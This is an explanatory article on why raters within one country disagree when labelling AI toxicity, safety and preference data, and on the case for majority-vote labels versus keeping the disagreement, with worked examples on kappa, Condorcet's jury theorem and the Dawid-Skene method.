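# Disagreement among raters from one country in AI safety and preference labels

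## How human judgments become safety and preference labels

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people called raters (also annotators or labelers) to judge texts. Raters decide whether a comment is abusive, whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, or which of two answers is better. Their judgments become labels, which developers use to train and test models. Several raters usually judge the same text, and they often disagree, even when they live in the same country and follow the same instructions. Most developers then combine their answers into one label.

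In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate a total of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five residents of the United States rated a Twitter comment that called another user "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two rated it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not at all toxic.

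A classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, usually learns from yes-or-no labels, so somebody has to decide where on the scale "toxic" begins. If it begins at "very toxic", the comment has two votes for toxic and three against, and it enters the training data as "not toxic". Training then pushes the classifier towards a low toxicity score for this comment and others worded like it, and a website that relies on the classifier will tend to let such insults through. The training data doesn't show that two raters found the comment very toxic, because its label is the same as that of a comment all five found harmless. Kumar and colleagues drew the line one step lower, at "moderately toxic", where the same five answers make the comment toxic by three votes to two.

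Close votes were common in this survey. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) reused the ratings in *Venire* and found that 30% of the comments had split three to two and only 15% had received five identical ratings. This is partly because Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked more of the comments on which raters had disagreed in a pilot, so the figures describe borderline comments rather than online comments in general. Using five raters was also a compromise. In another pilot, ten people rated each of 200 comments. The running average had settled within 10% of the ten-person average after two ratings for 37% of the comments, and after five ratings for 78%. For the rest, five ratings were an unreliable guide even to what ten people would have said.

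### Three kinds of judgment

A toxicity rating records how offensive, hateful or abusive a text is, and is usually used to train a classifier for moderating comments. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit whose users have included the New York Times, was trained on crowdworkers' toxicity labels. It will be shut down at the end of 2026, and Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, expect large language models to take over the labelling. Human ratings would still serve as the standard for judging the models' labels. Yue and Vance compared seven language models with the majority votes of crowd raters, and their largest test used 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. Finding this fault required the human votes. But human ratings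 may be becoming less independent of the models. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a move towards having people only check labels that a model has proposed, which pulls their answers towards the model's.

A safety rating is a judgment of whether a model's output is harmful, biased, misleading or against policy. Developers use these ratings to train filters and to score safety tests, in which they give a model risky prompts and count the answers that raters call unsafe. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset that Yue and Vance use, contains 78,874 turns from conversations between people and chatbots, 39% of them labelled "unsafe". Like most datasets, it has one label per turn, whereas DICES, another set of chatbot conversations, keeps each rater's rating.

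For a preference label, a rater reads a prompt and two or more answers and picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and those scores steer the training of the language model itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one such dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and raters split between an answer that rejected the idea and one that offered some methods. A preference label can thus carry a judgment about safety, and whichever answer wins the vote nudges the model towards refusing or complying the next time.

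### Majority votes, averages and gold labels

An aggregated label is a single label that a developer makes from several raters' judgments. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, describe majority voting as the usual method in language research, and Zhang and colleagues call it standard for reward models. The exact threshold can matter a good deal. In Civil Comments, the source of Yue and Vance's news comments, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic. Two thirds of the comments have four raters, and a two-two tie counts as toxic. A rule that required more than half would label every such tie non-toxic.

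Averaging keeps more information than voting, at least at first. In a Jigsaw dataset of online comments, each comment's score is the share of raters who marked it toxic. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) converts that score to a label using a cutoff of one half, so a comment that three of five raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all five did. On a graded scale, the average and the vote can also give different results. If the steps of Kumar and colleagues' scale run from 0 to 4, the Twitter insult's ratings are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their average is 1.8, which is below "moderately toxic" at 2, even though three of the five raters chose 2 or higher.

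Majority voting can also change how common toxicity appears to be. In Koshy and colleagues' count, 29% of individual ratings were "toxic", but only 21% of comments had a toxic majority. The share fell because voting discards outnumbered ratings, and more of those were "toxic" than "not toxic".

A gold label is one that the developer or its experts set and treat as correct. Teams use gold labels to catch careless raters and to grade the finished model. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of labelling projects. They reserve "gold" for labels set this way and note that a majority label is only "silver". Usage is loose, however, and Yue and Vance call majority votes gold. Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still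 produced one label for each because the next stage of the work required it.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Most teams judge the quality of their labels by inter-rater agreement. The plain percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two raters read the same 100 comments, that each calls 20 of them toxic, and that they give the same answer on 80:

| | Rater B: toxic | Rater B: not toxic |
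|---|---|---|
| Rater A: toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: not toxic | 10 | 70 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two people who each picked 20 comments at random would both say "toxic" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both say "not toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they would agree on 68% of the comments by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters have covered:

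κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value here is low because, as the table shows, at least one rater called 30 of the comments toxic, but both did so for only 10 of those. If rater B had marked all 100 comments "not toxic" without reading them, the two would still have agreed on 80, but kappa would have been zero.

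For preferences, Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, using a weighted version that penalises large differences more than small ones. The figure depends on which ratings a team keeps. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes collecting up to five ratings per sample from a pool of about 1,000 raters in the United States, keeping the three that agreed most, and removing the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the others. It reports kappas for helpfulness as high as 0.791, whereas Zhang and colleagues included the discarded ratings. Some of the gap may arise because the HelpSteer2 paper compares scores and Zhang and colleagues compare preferences, but dropping dissenting ratings raises kappa whether or not the dissenters were careless.

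There is also no settled threshold for a good kappa, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures. Their larger objection is that raters can agree because they all misread the question in the same way. A high kappa is evidence that the procedure gives consistent answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers capture toxicity or safety.

### Four sources of disagreement

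Kappa also doesn't show why two raters differed. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a paper on labelling online toxicity, sorts the causes into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. Harvey and colleagues group them in a similar way. Four sources of disagreement matter for what follows.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. A tired rater may click the wrong button, or see a swear word and mark a friendly joke as abuse. Such mistakes can be hard to tell from real differences of view. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and gave their reasons. They then checked their own work and one another's. Fewer pairs had more than one label after the self-check, and fewer still after the peer check, though some variation remained.

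The item itself may be unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Whether the text is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the rater cannot know. The Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to. The prompts behind preference labels can also be unclear. When a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer was a plain-English introduction written as the database, and the other was a command prompt. Both were reasonable readings of the request.

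Raters may also disagree because the instructions are unclear. Kumar and colleagues asked people in a pilot what they look for when they decide whether a comment is toxic, and about 19% mentioned profanity. If the instructions don't mention swearing, some raters will count it and others will not. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much instructions affect agreement. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The group given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

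Lastly, raters may hold different standards. Two people can read the insult about memes carefully, interpret it the same way, know exactly what the scale means, and still rate it differently because only one of them considers such abuse normal in online arguments. Raters' views on hitting animals likewise determine how they judge the pet owner's question. Guidelines can make such raters give the same answer, as they probably did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but the raters are then applying someone else's standard, and their own may differ as much as before.

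### Noise and systematic disagreement

Noise is variation that would not recur if the same people rated the same items again. It comes from slips, inattention, and guesses about unclear items or questions. Systematic disagreement recurs across items and repeated ratings because the raters hold different standards or beliefs.

Unclear items and instructions can cause either random noise, as slips do, or systematic disagreement, as differences in standards do. For example, a rater who cannot tell who wrote a slur may guess, and guess differently next week, while another may always assume the worst. In Röttger and colleagues' data, the group given only a short definition disagreed on much the same posts as the group that answered from personal feeling. This suggests that raters often fill such gaps with their own views, because if they had been guessing, the two patterns would be unlikely to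 match.

Researchers can check a rater's consistency by asking for the same judgment twice, but few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found 56 reporting such a check. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Repeating the question won't reveal every error, since a rater who has misunderstood the instructions is likely to misunderstand them again. Researchers can also use statistical models to separate each rater's steady tendency from the difficulty of the item and from random fluctuation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does this in a case study of raters who judged one another's labels, and attributes their disagreement mainly to stable differences between them, for instance in strictness. This result comes from one dataset, and the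 balance could well differ for toxicity or safety labels.

### Raters from one country

Raters from different countries may disagree because they read a translation, live under different speech laws, or know different rules about what a website may publish. Raters within one country largely share a language, a legal system and, on a given project, a set of instructions, so it is harder to attribute their remaining differences to these factors. All of Kumar and colleagues' raters lived in the United States and answered the same question about English-language comments, but for 85% of the comments, the five raters did not all give the same rating. Language and instructions can still affect ratings, because some raters read certain American English dialects better than others do, and two people can understand one instruction differently. But comparing raters within one country removes enough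 other explanations to make mistakes and differing standards the most likely ones.

A developer with five ratings of the Twitter insult can store either "not toxic" or the label distribution, the share of raters who chose each answer. Researchers disagree over which is better. Either way, the website must eventually show or hide the comment. A developer who stores one label settles the raters' disagreement for every later use of the data, while storing the distribution leaves that to whoever uses the data, who will need a rule for weighing two raters against three.

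## The case for one label per item

People who defend storing one label per item make two arguments. The first is that many items have a right answer, and several fallible raters find it more reliably together than any of them does alone. The second is that the developer decides what counts as toxic or safe, and the raters' job is to apply that decision even if they disagree with it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

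The mathematical argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its premises. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The members' errors are also independent, so one member's mistake on an item makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these premises, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

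Suppose that five raters each judge 70% of comments correctly. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. All five are right with probability 0.168, exactly four with probability 0.360, and exactly three with probability 0.309, which adds up to 0.837. A single rater gets 30 comments in 100 wrong, and the vote gets about 16 wrong. If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the result worse:

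| Number of raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

When the premises hold, there is a strong reason to discard outvoted ratings. Suppose one of five raters sees a swear word and labels a friendly joke toxic. The label distribution then marks the joke as 20% toxic, and a classifier trained on it learns the mistake along with the four correct ratings. A majority vote removes the mistake. Such mistakes may well be common, since raters often contradicted themselves in the work that Xu and Jurgens cite.

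The case for one label per item is strongest for questions of fact. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, where a rater who disagrees with the correct count has miscounted. Some safety questions are similar, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, because the answer doesn't depend on the rater's values. Majority labels can also work for value judgments if the item is clear enough. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), a study of two datasets on sexism, found that majority labels captured raters' opinions well when the sexism was clear. But raters mostly agree on such items anyway, so there is little disagreement for a majority vote to resolve.

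### Shared errors and missing answers

Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same text and the same instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes of error that can affect a whole group at once, including misleading evidence, shared concepts, and noise or heat. These usually make errors cluster, so a majority vote is less likely to correct them.

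Suppose that 80% of comments are straightforward, and each rater gets 80% of them right. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because friends are insulting each other as a joke, and each rater gets only 30% of them right. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of five is right on 94% of the straightforward comments and only 16% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 78.6%, compared with 83.7% if each rater independently had a 70% chance of being right on every comment. Hiring more raters would add little. Accuracy peaks at about 81% and then falls back towards 80%, because larger groups get the misleading comments wrong more often.

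The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. If people hold different standards for online abuse, there may be no such answer for the insult about memes, and then "right 70% of the time" is meaningless. A vote would still give a stable result with enough raters, but it would only show what most people think.

A defender of voting could accept this and change the question to "Would most adults in the United States call this toxic?", which has a right answer. But five raters are too few to answer it well when opinion is divided. If 60% of adults would call a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen adults will call it toxic only 68% of the time. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper on the role of raters in preference training, Coyne (2026) accepts that Condorcet's reasoning may justify yes-or-no labels for objective facts. For community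 standards, he prefers the percentage, because the developer is trying to measure the spread of opinion.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weigh them differently without knowing any of the right answers. Their problem was medical: several doctors had taken a patient's history, and the accounts differed. The method starts with rough guesses at the answers, uses them to estimate how often each rater errs, and then uses the error rates to improve the guesses. The makers of *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips with labels for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it in four steps:

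1. Estimate the right label for each item from the ratings, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the right labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results meet a stopping rule.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked example of the third step. Here it is with their numbers applied to toxicity. Suppose that 20% of all comments are toxic, and that three raters with the following records judge a new one:

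| | Share of toxic comments the rater calls toxic | Share of non-toxic comments the rater calls toxic | Rating of the new comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 75% | 40% | toxic |
| Rater B | 65% | 30% | toxic |
| Rater C | 90% | 20% | not toxic |

For each possible answer, the method multiplies how common that answer is by the chance that each rater would respond as they did:

Toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

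Not toxic: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. The vote was two to one for "toxic", but raters A and B often raise false alarms and most comments are harmless, so the method labels the comment "not toxic". Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. The method can therefore correct for a careless rater, but it will give the wrong label when a comment misleads every rater.

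When right answers exist, Dawid-Skene can recover substantially more of them than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates a pool of five expert raters, five mediocre ones and two adversarial ones, who are wrong more often than chance. With five ratings per item, the majority vote recovered 87.3% of the right labels and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points. The smaller gain may be more typical, since Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial raters in any data they had collected.

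### What Dawid-Skene does to a consistent minority

Suppose some raters are perfectly careful but have a stricter standard for insults than the rest. The method starts from estimates that mostly follow the majority's standard, so it counts the strict raters' disagreement as error. Because they disagree consistently, it will estimate a high false-alarm rate for them.

Suppose Dawid-Skene estimates that a minority of strict raters call 95% of "toxic" comments and 50% of "non-toxic" comments toxic, while the other raters call 90% and 10% of them toxic. Three strict raters then call a new comment toxic, and two of the others call it not toxic. If both kinds of comment are equally common, the estimated probability that this one is toxic is about 8%, although a majority vote would have labelled it toxic. A minority can therefore do worse under Dawid-Skene than under majority voting, where it wins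 when enough of its members happen to rate the same item.

The strict raters still influence the labels. If one of them calls a comment harmless, that is strong evidence that the majority would too. Passonneau and Carpenter point out more generally that biased raters can provide a lot of information about the true label. But here the strict raters' ratings only help to identify the majority's standard. The model allows only one true category per item, so it can't represent a second standard.

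A developer wants this correction if the strict raters have misunderstood the task, but if they disagree about what people should have to put up with online, the method suppresses their view more thoroughly than a vote would. It can't distinguish these cases because both produce the same pattern of ratings. The risk may be greater for some groups than for others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that the average agreement between raters and the aggregated labels was 0.37 for Black raters and 0.42 for White raters. This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and there was no significant gap by gender or politics.

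### The developer's rule as the standard

When people's standards differ on a text, a developer can decide the right label by writing a rule. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive labelling. The guidelines state one belief about what is hateful, and raters apply it even if they don't share it. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues don't think either method is better in general. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer at a social media company may need a model that enforces the company's policy. If a rater marks a post as hateful although the policy allows it, the label is wrong for the engineer's purpose, even if most people in the country would agree with the rater.

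Such policies can be very detailed. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. When raters disagree under such a policy, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix both. Outsiders can also read a published policy and object to it, which is harder when the standard exists only in the votes of anonymous raters.

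A rule also makes Condorcet's argument usable again. Once the rule determines the answer, raters can be right or wrong about it, and a vote or the Dawid-Skene model can correct their individual mistakes. But a misleading sentence in the rule may lead every rater to make the same mistake.

Developers can convey their standard to raters through instructions and examples, as OpenAI did in its early work on preference training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave raters written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. The researchers still agreed with the raters only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries, where random guessing would have given 25%.

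Three years later, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions better, with the help of about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They set a cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks but didn't apply it automatically, and they also considered which groups' sensitive topics each candidate felt able to judge.

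Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful but risky answer could therefore win in training and lose in the evaluation without any rater changing their mind about it. Storing one label per item makes sense if the label is meant to record the developer's priorities.

But Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that they or their raters were the right source of preferences. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, and they listed this as a limitation because several ratings would have shown where raters disagreed. Other developers gave raters more freedom. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and who did not select them for agreement.

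### When the rule is too general

The main objection to relying on the developer's rule is that raters must interpret a rule written in general terms, so their disagreement returns. InstructGPT's instructions asked raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement is often low. Even after the screening and chat-room discussions, InstructGPT's raters agreed only about 73% of the time. The wording can't be the only cause. The raters lived in several countries, and Ziegler and colleagues had seen considerable disagreement even among people who understood the task similarly, because many of the outputs they compared were so alike.

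Röttger and colleagues' experiment is a better test because all three groups judged the same posts. The group with only a short definition had to decide whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", but its members agreed no more often than those who answered from personal feeling. Telling raters that a standard exists therefore did not improve agreement without a detailed explanation of it. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 did not report even a short definition.

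Developers can respond to this disagreement by writing more detailed rules and training the raters. In the same experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. For the insult about memes, a developer could specify that mocking another user counts as toxic even when the insult is mild, and that swearing alone doesn't. All five raters, including the one who saw nothing toxic in the comment, could then apply the rule the same way.

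Developers rarely get labeling guidelines right at the first attempt. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the usual procedure, in which a team writes guidelines, has at least two raters label a sample independently, measures their agreement, and revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with a researcher on hand to answer questions. They also recommend short tasks, because tired raters make more mistakes.

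This reply is largely convincing where the aim is to enforce a policy, but no set of rules covers every case. Röttger and colleagues concede that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave gaps that raters must fill with their own judgment. They also cite work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without removing it, so they recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive labelling. Policies also change. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both revised their rules on transphobic speech. Some old labels will then be wrong under the new policy, and the developer will have to find and replace them.

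Very detailed rules can also raise agreement while making the labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting raters to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. Kraus and Kroll conclude that raters should rely on their ordinary understanding of such concepts, and that some tasks, such as identifying sexist language, have no single correct label.

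A defender of prescriptive labelling could answer that the researchers wrote a bad rule, and that when a rule is written down, people can at least find and change the faulty clause. That is a good answer for a company enforcing its own policy, but it doesn't help a developer who presents the labels as the public's view of violence. Those labels have to match what the public thinks, and raters who follow the rule closely can all give labels that don't.

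### AI raters and written principles

Some developers go further and have a language model do the rating. Coyne describes this as a major new trend. AI ratings cost much less than human ones, and in early studies they worked about as well or better. In one version, constitutional AI, the developers write a list of principles and a language model judges outputs against them. These principles are usually more specific than an instruction to "avoid harmfulness", so they reflect more of the developers' preferences.

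People then no longer rank the outputs, but they still set the standard. Usually the developers write the principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group from outside the company chooses them, such as a group representative of the public. Another variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, starts from human ratings and uses a language model to infer principles that would explain them. Human raters are also still useful for checking the labels that models propose, despite the loss of independence that Munir and colleagues describe.

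Using one model removes disagreement between raters, but the model still has to interpret the principles. To apply a rule against harmful answers, it needs some notion of what "harmful" covers. Coyne suggests that this notion comes from the text on which the model first trained, and that it may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. If the developers had something else in mind, the model may consistently apply the wrong standard. With several human raters, a vague principle tends to produce split votes, so the developers can see that they need to rewrite it. One rating from one model doesn't reveal the problem, so they would have to look for it by rating the same outputs several times, trying other models, or asking people.

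## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Perspectivists think that people who fully understand a subjective question will still answer it differently, and that a dataset should preserve their answers. A developer can take a split vote as a sign that the rule needs rewriting, but perspectivists think many split votes occur even when the rule is fine.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked people to read sentences from medical texts and say how two terms in each were related, such as whether a drug treated a disease or caused it. Based on the results, they listed seven "myths" about labelling, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that detailed guidelines help.

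This position later became known as "data perspectivism". *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical narratives, dates the Perspectivist Data Manifesto to 2020. The manifesto's signatories urge researchers to publish datasets without aggregating the labels. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) then distinguished a weak form of perspectivism from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments of each item but may still reduce them to one label, even by majority vote. Strong perspectivists keep the separate judgments while they train and test the model. Defenders of one label per item can accept the weak form, so the dispute is over the strong one.

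Researchers use different terms for this subject. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the raters can't all be right. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) lists "subjectivity", "uncertainty", "pluralistic" and "descriptive" as other terms for related work, the last from Röttger and colleagues.

### The spread of opinion as the fact to record

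One argument for the strong form is that some questions have several reasonable answers. If so, careful raters will disagree, and hiring more of them won't end the disagreement. A dataset that stores only the most popular answer then misrepresents how people read the text, and an accurate one would record the spread of answers.

One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences reported that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A reader could infer from the mention of a shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so, and raters split on whether it expresses this. They all agreed on another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The votes showed that the second sentence was clearer, while a single label for each would have made them look equally clear. Plank gives an example from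 conversation, in which one person asks "Everything ok?" and the other answers "I'm just mad at my agent". The answer could be interpreted as yes or no.

Aroyo and Welty go much further than these examples require. They claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which would imply that a rater who miscounts the "Susans" in a document isn't wrong. Plank's position is easier to defend because she accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, and counts slips of attention as errors.

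Aroyo and Welty also argue against using more detailed guidelines to remove disagreement. Under one set of guidelines, which took more than a year to write, raters had to treat geographic relations as static. A sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital therefore counts as locating her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. The rule produces agreement by making raters choose an answer they may not believe.

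Preference labels raise the same issue, because a prompt can have several good answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this within Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. Even the year of independence has two defensible answers there, 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts, two or more answers each had approval from at least two judges, so a developer who kept only the top answer would have discarded other approved answers.

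That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the 79% the study found. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since random clicking would not produce the coherent local and practical considerations that Chua and colleagues found behind some of the discarded answers.

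### What the targets of abuse may notice

Another argument is that even if a right answer exists, the majority may not find it. Some abuse depends on slang, history or local knowledge that most readers lack. The people it targets are more likely to have that knowledge, but they are usually a minority of the raters, so a majority vote will overrule the raters who understood the text. Basile and colleagues note that this problem arises wherever the real experts are a minority.

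Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student raters did. Munir and colleagues conclude that the students underestimated aggression. But the same result could also mean that community members overestimated it, perhaps because they wanted to protect their neighbours. A researcher would need independent evidence of what the posts meant or led to in order to decide between these explanations.

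The same review reports that people with direct experience of a subject were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers. Elsewhere it cites the same work for the claim that volunteers are 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers, and credits their motivation. The figure therefore can't show how much the experience itself contributed. A more persuasive finding is that academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. The readers themselves are plainly the better judges of that.

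Knowledge can also mislead raters. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were far more likely than ordinary crowdworkers to see a relation that a sentence didn't express, because they knew it was true. Someone who has often met a certain kind of abuse might similarly see it in an innocent remark. A developer can't investigate whether knowledge has helped or misled raters without knowing which raters gave which labels. This argument supports recording who the raters are more than storing the spread of opinion, because if the targeted group is right about a comment, the dataset needs only that group's label.

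### A minority that keeps losing the vote

The remaining argument is about influence. Suppose that a pool of raters contains two groups. Group A makes up 75% of the pool, and 30% of its members call a certain comment toxic. Group B makes up 25%, and 80% of its members call it toxic. The share of the whole pool that calls it toxic is:

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.225 + 0.200 = 0.425

Since 42.5% is less than half, the majority label is "not toxic", although four out of five members of group B disagree.

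In practice a developer asks only a few raters. With five drawn at random, the label comes out "toxic" about 36% of the time, and a good deal depends on how many of the five belong to group B:

| Raters from group B | How often this happens | Chance that the label is "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 49% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 74% |

If the developer has the comment labelled twice, each time by five new raters, the two labels will differ 46% of the time. Without a record of the raters' groups, this stable difference between A and B looks like random error. The usual remedy is to hire more raters. With 101 of them, the label would be "toxic" only about 6% of the time, so it would be far more consistent but would rarely reflect group B's view.

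Group B will be outvoted in the same way on every comment where group A leans clearly the other way, whereas an individual who is outvoted once may be in the majority next time. Even if every member of B called the comment toxic, the total share of toxic votes would be only 47.5%.

Group B still has some influence. When 80% of B call a comment toxic, the majority label becomes "toxic" once 40% of A agree, whereas A voting alone would need 50%. B can also affect the label on small panels, since five raters from A alone would produce the label "toxic" only 16% of the time. The argument is strongest for small groups whose views differ sharply from everyone else's, but it doesn't show that every such group deserves more influence, because a minority can be prejudiced too.

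Recruiting a more diverse pool doesn't solve the problem. Even if the pool in the example matched the country's population exactly, the label would still be "not toxic". *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) makes this point about recruitment and adds that majority voting distorts averages, because it always discards the less popular ratings. In the example, 42.5% of the ratings are "toxic", but only 36% of the five-rater labels would be.

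Some evidence suggests that real safety labels hide such differences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a set of rules to each demographic group's safety ratings and another set to the majority labels. Most groups had rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The paper suggests adding these rules to the majority's. But the rules can only make an item count as more unsafe, so they can't represent a group that finds something less harmful than the majority does, as might happen with a slur the group has reclaimed. Adding rules from more groups would make the filter steadily stricter.

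### What a dataset can keep

The simplest alternative to a single label is the label distribution. For the comment above, it would be 42.5% toxic and 57.5% not toxic. Users of the data can still work out the majority label. But the distribution doesn't show the difference between the two groups, because it would be the same if each group had split 42.5 to 57.5. It also doesn't show whether the same people dissent on item after item.

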